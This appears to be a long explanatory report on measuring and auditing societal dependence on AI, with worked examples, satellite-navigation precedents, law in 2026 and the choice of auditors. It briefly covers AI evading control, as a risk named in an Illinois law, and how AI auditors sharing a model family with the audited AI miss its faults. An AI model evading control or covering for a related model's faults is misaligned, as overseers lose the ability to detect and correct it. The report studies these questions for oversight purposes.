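Suppose that losing AI directly costs a country's payments system 10% of its output and its hospitals 20%. Payments also lose 0.1 of any hospital loss, and hospitals lose 0.5 of any payments loss, because unpaid suppliers stop delivering. The two equations are

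Payments loss = 10% + 0.1 × hospital loss

Hospital loss = 20% + 0.5 × payments loss

Substituting the second equation into the first gives a payments loss of 12% ÷ 0.95, or 12.6%, and therefore a hospital loss of 26.3%. Both totals include the losses that payments and hospitals pass back and forth.

| Stage | Payments loss | Hospital loss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct losses only | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| After each reacts to the other's direct loss | 12.0% | 25.0% |
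| After one more round | 12.5% | 26.0% |
| Final totals | 12.6% | 26.3% |

With more functions, a computer can solve all the equations at once, using q = (I − A)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix.

The model can help a government decide where to put a reserve. *Risk Management for Leontief‐Based Interdependent Systems* (Jiang and Haimes, 2004) shows that managing where the initial loss falls can greatly reduce the loss that spreads. In the example, if the government has enough trained people to prevent five points of direct loss in one of the two functions, sending them to the hospitals would reduce the hospital loss by 5.3 points and the payments loss by 0.5. Sending them to payments would reduce the payments loss by 5.3 points and the hospital loss by 2.6. Protecting payments therefore reduces the combined loss more, even though hospitals have the larger loss. The government might still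 choose the hospitals, since a point of lost treatment may do more harm than a point of late payments.

A test that withdraws AI from one hospital while everyone else keeps it measures something close to the direct loss. A nationwide outage would show the total loss, including knock-on losses. An auditor who used figures from a nationwide outage for c, the direct loss, would therefore count the knock-on losses twice.

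### What the model leaves out

Haimes and Jiang describe the linear model as a first-order approximation to a more general one. Its coefficients are fixed, so if a 2% loss of payments reduces hospital services by 1%, a 40% loss must reduce them by 20%. Real hospitals may not notice the smaller loss but may close wards because of the larger one. Duration matters too, since hospitals can get by on credit for a week but perhaps not for three months. The 2001 paper includes a preliminary version that follows losses over time, but somebody would still have to estimate how fast each function deteriorates and recovers.

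The model can even produce impossible results. If the direct losses were 60% and 80%, the hospitals' total loss would be 116%. A modeller could cap the total at 100%, but the error suggests that the model is least reliable in the disasters that matter most.

It also assumes that nobody adapts. A hospital might persuade suppliers to wait for payment or move clerks onto the wards, so the real loss could be smaller. But people can also make things worse, for example by hoarding medicine.

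The hardest part is filling in A. According to the University of Virginia's *The Interdependence of Infrastructures has Big Implications*, Haimes' team used figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which records trade between industries. Trade is a reasonable guide to how much a car factory needs steel, but a poor one to how much a hospital needs the courts or the medical schools, which may not charge it anything. For the functions that depend most on human judgement, the auditor would have to ask people or study past disruptions. She should then try a range of coefficients. If hospitals lost as much as payments did, rather than half as much, their total loss would be 33.3% instead of 26.3%.

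The model also counts only lost output, so it leaves out wrong decisions. For these reasons, it is better for finding links worth examining more closely than for producing a national figure.

### Satellite navigation as a precedent

Britain has already tried to work out how far it depends on one widely shared technology, global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) such as America's GPS. These systems give phones and ships their position, and give telecoms networks and stock exchanges a very accurate time. The Government Office for Science's *Satellite-derived Time and Position* (2018) examined what information each critical sector needed, how accurate that information had to be, where it came from, what standards applied, what would happen without it, what backups existed, and what future infrastructure would need.

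They found that awareness of the dependence had not kept up with it. Even careful operators might not know how much they relied on satellites, because some master clocks and internet time services that seemed independent got their time from GNSS receivers. An AI auditor has the same difficulty with software that calls a model but was not bought as AI.

Backups had hidden dependencies too. In a trial on the ship *Galatea*, jamming GPS also disabled the satellite communications and the distress system, and made the clocks go wrong. The crew would normally have fallen back on radar and the gyrocompass, but both gave warnings because they also used GPS. The review also describes a real failure on 26 January 2016, when a faulty data upload put the GPS time signal out by 13.7 millionths of a second for several hours. Digital radio failed in parts of Britain, and there were problems with digital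 television in Spain and public safety communications in the United States. One British telecoms operator kept its network running on atomic clocks but needed four days to clear the alarms and return to normal.

The review didn't reduce its findings to a score. It recommended that operators report their reliance to the government department responsible for their sector, and that the Cabinet Office assess overall reliance. A national AI audit could copy this arrangement.

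### The cost of losing the satellites

*The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (Flytkjær and Sabri, 2023) estimates that a seven-day outage would cost £7.6 billion and a 24-hour outage £1.4 billion. Flytkjær and Sabri listed the uses of GNSS in each sector, interviewed more than 20 experts, and estimated what each use was worth and what its sudden loss would cost. They wrote the report for the UK Space Agency in 2021, using economic data from 2019.

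| Sector | Yearly benefit (£ million) | Loss in a seven-day outage (£ million) | Main reason for the loss, or lack of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency services | 5,805 | 3,534 | Staff take longer to find callers and send vehicles |
| Roads | 5,674 | 1,660 | Journeys take longer, even for drivers who don't use GNSS |
| Shipping and ports | 568 | 1,500 | Automatic cranes stop |
| Farming | 524 | 224 | Tractors work fields less precisely |
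| Aviation | 188 | 4 | Aircraft have other ways to navigate |
| Finance | 2 | 0 | Precise clocks keep time without the signal |

GNSS brings Britain an estimated £13.6 billion a year, or about £260 million a week. A week without it would cost roughly 29 times that weekly benefit. For some uses, only the loss or only the benefit was estimated. Flytkjær and Sabri estimated only the loss for ports, for example. If we leave such uses out, the ratio is still about 26.

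The two figures differ mostly because they use different baselines. The benefit estimate compares GNSS with the best alternative people could have built if it had never existed, while the loss estimate compares it with whatever they could use tomorrow. An AI's yearly savings are an equally poor guide to what its sudden loss would cost, because the savings don't show whether anybody has kept a working alternative.

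An industry can use a technology heavily without depending on it much, as aviation does with GPS. Real disruptions support a low estimate of aviation's dependence. London Economics' *Flying blind* (2024) examined GPS interference at two American airports in 2022 and found that delays, diversions and cancellations were close to the annual average. Both disruptions were local, so they don't show how well aviation would cope if every airport lost GPS at once.

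The British estimates are probably too low in some respects. Flytkjær and Sabri assumed that backups would work as planned, and the estimate of zero loss for finance depends heavily on this assumption. They also accepted experts' accounts of their own sectors, but warned that this could make the results too optimistic. Finally, they treated the outage as an isolated event, although a solar storm that disabled satellites might also cut off electricity.

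RNT Foundation's *$1.32B/day Damage w/o GNSS* (2017) says that an earlier version of the study recommended a timing service called STL as one of the two most widely applicable protections against losing GNSS. The later version reports that STL itself depends on GNSS.

The estimate for farming is the most relevant to AI because it accounts for lost skill. GNSS lets a tractor driver reduce the overlap between neighbouring passes from about 30 cm to 4 cm. Flytkjær and Sabri assumed that a farmer who had relied on GNSS for a decade would, without it, have twice the overlap of a farmer who had never had it. They found anecdotes to support this but no recent large experiments. A national estimate for AI would need a similar assumption for nearly every profession, unless auditors had tested people without AI.

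Comparisons between editions also need to account for changes in assumptions. The estimated loss rose by £2.5 billion, or nearly half, from £5.2 billion in the 2017 study, but about £2.1 billion of that increase came from assuming a seven-day outage instead of a five-day one. Greater use of GNSS added £1.2 billion, and better backups subtracted almost exactly as much.

The dependence has persisted even though it is known. The government's *Positioning, navigation and timing overview* still describes Britain's position and timing services as almost completely satellite-based. In October 2025, the UK Hydrographic Office hosted representatives of 19 government bodies to discuss the risks and how the systems depend on each other. The dependence may persist partly because protection costs one organisation money and mostly benefits others. London Economics' *Resilient Time Dissemination* found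 signs that operators had too little incentive to buy more reliable timing, given the wider damage a failure would do. The claims agency is in a similar position, because it loses no money when its claimants' landlords go unpaid.

### Existing indices and dashboards

No index appears to measure what a whole society could do without AI, but several measure related things. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard inspired by the theory of gradual disempowerment, collects recent news and indicators of AI's growing influence on the economy, culture and society. Influence is closer to reliance than to dependence. For example, a dashboard could record that AI wrote half of a country's news without showing whether enough journalists remained to write it without AI.

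CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn, measures countries' reliance on foreign technology in its *Digital Dependence Index* (2022). A country's score is the share of its demand for certain digital technologies that foreign suppliers meet, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The index covered 23 countries, whose scores for 2019 ranged from 0.47 to 0.92. It combines hardware, software and intellectual property, using patents as a proxy for intellectual property.

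The index measures dependence on suppliers, grouped by nationality. If Britain replaced every American AI model with a British one, its score would improve, but caseworkers would be no better at deciding claims by hand. According to the methodology, a low score can also mean that a country buys little technology of any kind. A high share doesn't show how much harm a cut-off would do. CASSIS notes that losing foreign chip-design software could cause an economic crisis, while losing most phone apps would not, but the index doesn't separate critical products from ordinary ones.

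The choice of weights can change the result. CASSIS publishes four versions of the index. One gives hardware and software 45% each and intellectual property 10%, while another gives hardware and software 10% each and intellectual property 80%. A hypothetical country that scored 0.8 on hardware, 0.8 on software and 0.4 on intellectual property would get 0.76 on the first and 0.48 on the second. CASSIS treats 0.5 as the point where domestic and foreign suppliers are equally important, so the country would be mostly dependent in the first version and mostly independent in the second. Publishing several versions at least lets readers see how much the weights matter.

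The index is still useful for questions about foreign pressure. Mayer and Lu (2023), in *Digital Autonomy?*, used it to compare countries over a decade and found that the United States was the most autonomous in digital infrastructure, China had gained the most, and Europe had fallen further behind both. A new edition, CASSIS's *Digital Dependence Index 2.0*, compares 51 countries, and its website is due in autumn 2026.

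### Uses that strengthen people and uses that weaken them

A common objection to all such figures is that they count harmful and helpful uses together. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily be disempowered in a way that matters. Many would be glad to have the work done for them. A reader of the essay compares this reliance to playing a musical instrument, which lets people make music they couldn't produce with their voices.

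The piano example also shows that dependence can be harmless. A pianist can't perform a sonata without a piano, but she decides what to play, can predict what each key will do, and hears her mistakes. The essay suggests asking whether people can predict how an AI system will behave, because control alone may not be enough. If an AI gave someone a remote control for the universe with unlabeled buttons, that person would have enormous power but little ability to get what they wanted, because they couldn't predict what each button would do.

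People can also report whether they feel disempowered, and the essay recommends interviewing users to help interpret adoption figures. Interviews can reveal problems a statistician wouldn't think to look for, but like questionnaires, they can't replace testing how well people perform without AI.

The objection is a good reason not to treat adoption as a measure of harm, but auditors still need adoption figures to decide which professions to test. A statistics office could combine these figures with tests by inviting a random sample of people from its survey of AI use to do a short piece of their ordinary work without AI. The office could then see which people can work without AI among those who use it equally often. It would have to repeat the tests to measure change.

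### What a national report should show

A national report should begin by naming the weakest functions. For each one, it should show how long the function would stay within its impact tolerance if its main supplier failed, and how long if all AI became unavailable everywhere. With 240 competent caseworkers, for example, the claims agency would last about 2.6 weeks without AI. Each entry should also show who would be harmed after that, and how badly. The list should include untested functions, marked as untested, because otherwise a country could improve its results by testing less.

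The audit report should present test results separately from model estimates. For payments and hospitals, it would give the direct losses first, then the estimated totals with a range for different coefficients. Readers who doubt the model could still use the direct losses.

Next, the report should list shared points of failure. The list should cover concentration among suppliers as well as the people, records and older software that several fallbacks depend on. If several agencies plan to use the same former caseworkers, the government could train more people or decide in advance which agency gets them. It could also test a few shared fallbacks by withdrawing AI from several functions on the same day, since in separate drills each agency could borrow the same people in turn.

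Finally, the report should show trends, using the same scenarios and tests each time. If the claims agency lasted 3.3 weeks in one report and 2.9 in the next, its caseworkers might have lost skill, or weekly claims might have risen from 10,000 to 11,000 while all 400 caseworkers remained competent. The report should separate changes in workload, skill, staffing and backups, as the British estimates did for GNSS. For public bodies that vote, it could also track how many decisive coalitions still contain only people, as Moon and Boudreaux recommend.

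Detecting trends in skill requires fairly large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 55% in the share of a profession that passes an unaided test, auditors would need to test about 1,500 people each time. Doing this every year for every profession would be very expensive. A country could instead test the professions that its weakest functions rely on every year and rotate through the others. It would need to test the slow-changing professions often enough to notice a decline before the last competent people retired.

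## Reaching a finding and deciding who audits

After the tests, an auditor has to tell the people responsible for a function what the results mean. For each failure she tested, her finding should state the function, the tolerance, the measured result and her confidence in it. At the invented claims agency, the function is deciding benefit claims. Suppose managers agreed before the tests that staff must decide every urgent claim in the week it arrives. Suppose also that 60 of 100 randomly chosen caseworkers passed an unaided test, and that caseworkers caught 90 of 200 planted errors.

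| | Full service | Urgent claims | Checking the AI's drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure tested | All AI unavailable | All AI unavailable | AI available but sometimes wrong |
| Tolerance | A backlog of 20,000 | All 2,000 urgent claims decided each week | None set before the test |
| Result | 2,400 decisions a week, so the backlog reaches its limit in 2.6 weeks | 240 competent people for work that needs 200 | 45% of planted errors caught |
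| 95% confidence interval | 2.5 to 2.8 weeks | 207 to 273 people | 38% to 52% |
| Confidence | High, because even 400 competent people would last only 3.3 weeks | Moderate, because the margin is thin | High for the kinds of error planted, unknown for others |

The agency can probably protect urgent claims without AI, but it can't sustain its full service for more than about two and a half weeks. While the AI is working, caseworkers miss more than half of the errors planted in its drafts.

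The finding on urgent claims needs the most caution. If only 207 caseworkers are competent and one in ten is away, the rest can decide about 1,860 claims a week, which leaves about 140 urgent ones undecided. Staff would also have to pick out the urgent claims by hand. The auditor should include both points in the finding itself, because a minister may read only that.

Averaging these results would hide whether the agency can still decide urgent claims. Without AI, it can decide 100% of urgent claims and 24% of all claims, and it catches 45% of planted errors. The average of the three is 56%. If training raised the catch rate to 91% while the number of competent caseworkers fell to 130, the average would still be 56%, but 700 urgent claims a week would go undecided.

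The agency never set a limit for missed errors, so the auditor can report the 45% but can't say whether the agency passed. Its managers should set a limit before the next test.

### The dispute over acceptable dependence

An agency might be right to exceed its tolerance if staying within it would take more resources than it is worth. People disagree about how much dependence on AI a society should accept.

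One side argues that societies gain by giving up old skills. Few people regret that clerks no longer add long columns of figures by hand, and time spent maintaining an unused skill can't be spent learning a useful one. Caputo expects AI to help outsiders question government decisions, and argues that it could also make agencies better at handling complex problems such as pandemics and climate change. Someone who accepts this may see little reason to keep an agency simple enough for people to run without AI.

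A human fallback can also be worse for the people it serves. In the Veterans Health Administration's study, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by 4.9 percentage points. If that gain holds elsewhere, doctors will find adenomas in about 49 fewer patients for every 1,000 examinations they do without AI to stay in practice. A complete fallback may also cancel out everything the AI saves. The claims agency would need 1,000 competent caseworkers to decide all its claims by hand indefinitely, as many as if it had never bought the AI.

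The other side replies that some functions must stay recoverable. A government that finds its benefits system unjust, for example, must be able to correct or stop the AI without abandoning claimants. Caputo is hopeful about AI in government but warns that vendors could gain leverage over the agencies that depend on them. He recommends audit rights, portable systems, staff who can evaluate AI, and public development of AI for core functions. These measures mostly reduce dependence on suppliers and would help little if the objection were to AI itself. He also notes that US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", while the government was cutting its expert workforce. The experts who left may have been the people agencies would have relied on if the AI failed.

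For any one function, the answer depends mainly on how reversible the loss is, how likely withdrawal is, and what a reserve costs.

Claimants can receive missed payments later, but an evicted family may not get its home back. Lost skills also differ in whether they can be recovered. The Finnish accountants could relearn their work, but if all of a country's radiologists who could read scans without AI had retired, nobody would be left to teach new ones how.

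The likelihood of withdrawal is harder to judge. The PRA tells firms to ignore probability when they set a tolerance, but a government deciding how much to spend on a reserve can't ignore it. Its estimate has to include the chance that people will choose to stop the AI. That chance may look small only because there is no reserve, since no minister will order a shutdown that leaves claimants without food.

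An estimate of cost can narrow the disagreement. The agency can keep 20 people at a time working without AI by hiring 12 extra caseworkers. If each costs £40,000 a year, this reserve costs £480,000 a year. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a four-week loss of all AI, and that nobody could decide urgent claims during it without the reserve. The reserve would protect 8,000 urgent claims in such an outage, or 400 a year on average, at £1,200 each. Officials who don't trust the 5% can instead calculate how likely an outage must be to justify the reserve. If they think protecting an urgent claim is worth £3,000, the reserve is worth its cost when the yearly chance of such an outage is above 2%.

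Keeping 600 more caseworkers to sustain the full service would cost £24 million a year, fifty times as much, and would mainly help people who could wait for back payments. On these figures, the agency should keep a reserve for urgent claims and accept that it depends on AI for the rest.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Four sets of rules relate to dependence on AI, but none expressly requires an organisation to test how well its people work without AI.

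The EU's AI Act covers people in the most detail. Its main rule on human oversight, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system with a button or something similar. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that overseers should understand what the system can and can't do. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

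These duties would cover an EU agency that used AI to assess benefit claims, but the EU has postponed them for this group of uses until 2 December 2027, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026). After that date, an auditor could argue that caseworkers who miss most planted errors lack the necessary competence, but neither article requires the agency to plant any. A stop button also wouldn't help staff process the 10,000 claims that arrive the week after the AI is switched off.

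Besides the register of suppliers, DORA requires EU financial firms to have exit plans for services that support critical or important functions. A firm must document and test how it would move the service to another supplier or bring it in-house. This deals well with supplier dependence, but a bank could meet the requirement by switching to a rival model or running one on its own computers, without finding out whether its staff could do the work without AI. The law also doesn't cover benefits agencies or hospitals.

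Britain's regime for critical third parties regulates suppliers directly. Its rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but bound no supplier until the Treasury designated it, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists the first designations, which took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover companies belonging to Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The regulators' expectations, set out in the Bank of England's *SS6/24* (2024), include mapping, managing risks in the supplier's own supply chain, and planning for the termination of a service. FinregE's *PS16/24*, a software vendor's summary, says that each supplier must also set a maximum tolerable level of disruption and test itself against scenarios.

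None of the first four companies designated is mainly an AI developer, although the government says it may add others. The chair of the Treasury Committee, which had asked for AI companies to be designated too, still welcomed the designations, according to Financial Institutions News (2026). The regulators oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system, and banks remain responsible for their own supplier risks. The regime may make a cloud outage less likely, but it doesn't examine what a bank's staff could do during one.

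Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers under a law signed on 6 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement from 2028 to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditors check whether a company has complied with the law's safety rules, which centre on a published framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, through weapons, unsupervised crimes by an AI, or an AI evading control. A month without benefit decisions wouldn't meet this definition, and the audit doesn't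 cover the skills of the model's users.

Caputo's proposals for US agencies would come closer to a dependency audit. He wants each agency to keep a "Model and System Dossier" that records, among other things, whether human reviewers have discretion and use it. But he would require little documentation for a system that only sorts incoming mail. That could be a serious gap in an audit of dependence, because caseworkers can't decide claims that nobody has sorted.

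### Choosing an auditor

No single kind of auditor combines good access, independence and skill.

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency itself | Excellent, including to unofficial shortcuts | Poor, because its managers answer for the result | Knows claims but may never have run a withdrawal test |
| A sector regulator | Good if the law lets it demand records and tests | Good, unless it has approved or promoted the AI | Knows the sector but may have few test designers |
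| A national audit office | Good in public bodies, often limited at private suppliers | Very good if it reports to the legislature | Strong on evidence and costs but needs outside caseworkers |
| An outside firm | Whatever the contract or the law allows | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Can hire specialists but has no agreed standard to follow |

The Illinois law is a useful model for hiring an outside firm. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and must get access to all the materials it reasonably needs. Its report must list the staff involved, any conflicts of interest and the method, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then publishes a redacted copy within 30 days.

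But the developer still chooses the auditor, who may hope for next year's contract. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore rank an outside firm that the audited body pays below one that a third party appoints and pays. British financial regulation offers a partial alternative. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority (2024) rules for critical third parties, a "skilled person" can report directly to the regulator.

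People also disagree about whether enough competent auditors exist. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that TechNet, an industry group, objected to having private firms make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. TechNet's objection applies even more to dependency audits, which have no official standard. The best answer is to publish the method in enough detail for others to repeat the test.

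A national audit office would probably be the best choice to lead the audit of the claims agency. It could choose the dates and the people to test, while the agency supplied the files and switched off the AI. Experienced caseworkers from another agency could mark the decisions.

### Using AI to audit dependence on AI

An AI could make the audit much cheaper by searching thousands of contracts for undeclared models or by marking caseworkers' decisions. But if the agency's AI habitually gives too little weight to psychiatrists' letters, and the auditor marks the unaided test with the same model, it may mark a caseworker wrong for giving such a letter proper weight. The auditor would then underestimate what people can do and miss a fault in the AI.

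Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on three things: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor's AI shares with the AI under audit, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence undetected. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's auditor who used the agency's own model and relied on that model's account of its work would therefore get 0.

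Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the danger with a hypothetical AI that checks a company's purchases. An internal team audits it with a second AI from the same model family. They assume that 90% of the second AI's misses have causes it shares with the first, so it catches only 9.9% of the faults the first one missed. If the team reports 60% of what it catches, the audit reveals 5.9% of those faults. In the same mathematical model, an internal team with unrelated technology and tamper-proof records reveals at least 51.6% of each kind of fault, while an outside firm that uses the audited model family reveals as little as 8.9%.

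Ghanem and Al-Bander chose these inputs rather than measuring them, and other plausible choices give results from 2.0% to 15.7% instead of 5.9%. The result is a good reason to avoid a shared model, but it can't show how well a particular audit would work. Adding more AIs may not help much either. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes.

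People should therefore decide the correct answers for the unaided and seeded-error tests, at least for a random sample large enough to check the AI's marking. An AI can safely do more of the search for hidden tools, because a person can confirm each one it finds, though she won't know which ones it missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander also require a named human to sign the opinion. That signature means little if the auditor can't read a claim file without AI, so an audit office should test its own staff too.

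### How organisations game audits

Managers who fear a bad result can rehearse for an announced drill. The auditor can prevent much of this by choosing the date and keeping it from them. She should also compare staffing, overtime and the mix of claims during the drill with those of ordinary weeks. People who practise for a drill may also be better prepared for a real outage, but if they practise only just before audits, the result reflects only the few weeks a year when they are well prepared.

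Hand-picked staff can distort the result more. If managers offer 100 of their best caseworkers and 95 pass, the auditor would estimate that 380 of the 400 are competent, when the true number might be 240. She should draw names from the payroll at random and account for everybody she draws. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a suitable rule for audit records, which is to state whether the observation was complete, which population it came from, and what the auditor left out and why. Suppose she draws 100 names, 20 people don't turn up, and 56 of the other 80 pass. The pass rate is 70% among those who turned up, but it could be from 56% to 76% across all 100, so she should report that range.

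A third trick is to change the tolerance after seeing the result. With 240 competent caseworkers, the backlog after four weeks would be 30,400. If managers then raised the tolerance from 20,000 to 31,000, they could announce that the agency can survive a month without AI. To prevent this, the agency should send its tolerance and the reasons for it to the audit office before the test. The agency can still change a tolerance that turns out to be wrong, but the report should compare the result with both the original and the new one.

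Managers can also pass by testing a milder failure, such as the loss of one supplier when a rival can take over the next day. The auditor should state in the first sentence of the finding which failure she tested. Caseworkers could catch every planted error by rejecting every draft, so the agency should publish their false-alarm rate beside their detection rate, as Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend for auditors. Every figure also needs a clear unit. The Pentagon claimed to have moved 90% of its classified work off Claude, but gave no clear unit for that figure.

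### When to repeat an audit

A provider may replace a model several times between yearly audits. Much of the finding would still hold, because an update doesn't immediately change how many claims caseworkers can decide by hand. The seeded-error result is more likely to become outdated, since a new model may make different mistakes and produce more persuasive explanations for them.

Caputo proposes that a US agency should have to update its records, notify the public and explain the expected effects when there is a "material" change of model. The signs of such a change are a significant shift in outcomes, in the factors behind them, in how the model affects different groups, or in its basic design. The agency would set thresholds for outcomes in advance, so it couldn't later dismiss a large shift as minor.

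Changes in the workforce should also trigger a dependency audit. Suppose a better model lets the agency cut its caseworkers from 400 to 300, and 60% of those who remain are competent. That leaves 180 competent caseworkers, too few to decide all 2,000 urgent claims a week. The AI's decisions might not have changed, so Caputo's signs might not reveal the problem.

The agency could use a different schedule for each part of the audit:

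- Update the map of suppliers whenever a vendor or model changes.
- Plant errors every three months and after any material change of model. Four rounds of 200 errors would take less than 0.2% of caseworkers' time.
- Test unaided skill every six months at first, because skills can fade within months, and once a year if the results are stable.
- Run a withdrawal drill every year, and again after large staff cuts or a reorganisation.

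These intervals are judgements rather than research findings, and the agency should adjust them as results come in. It should be cautious about calling skills stable, because testing 100 caseworkers each time would usually miss a fall in the pass rate from 60% to 50%. Testing all 400 would take longer but remove the sampling error.

Each finding should include a date and a list of changes that would invalidate it, such as a new model, the loss of 40 competent caseworkers, or a rise in urgent claims above 2,400 a week.
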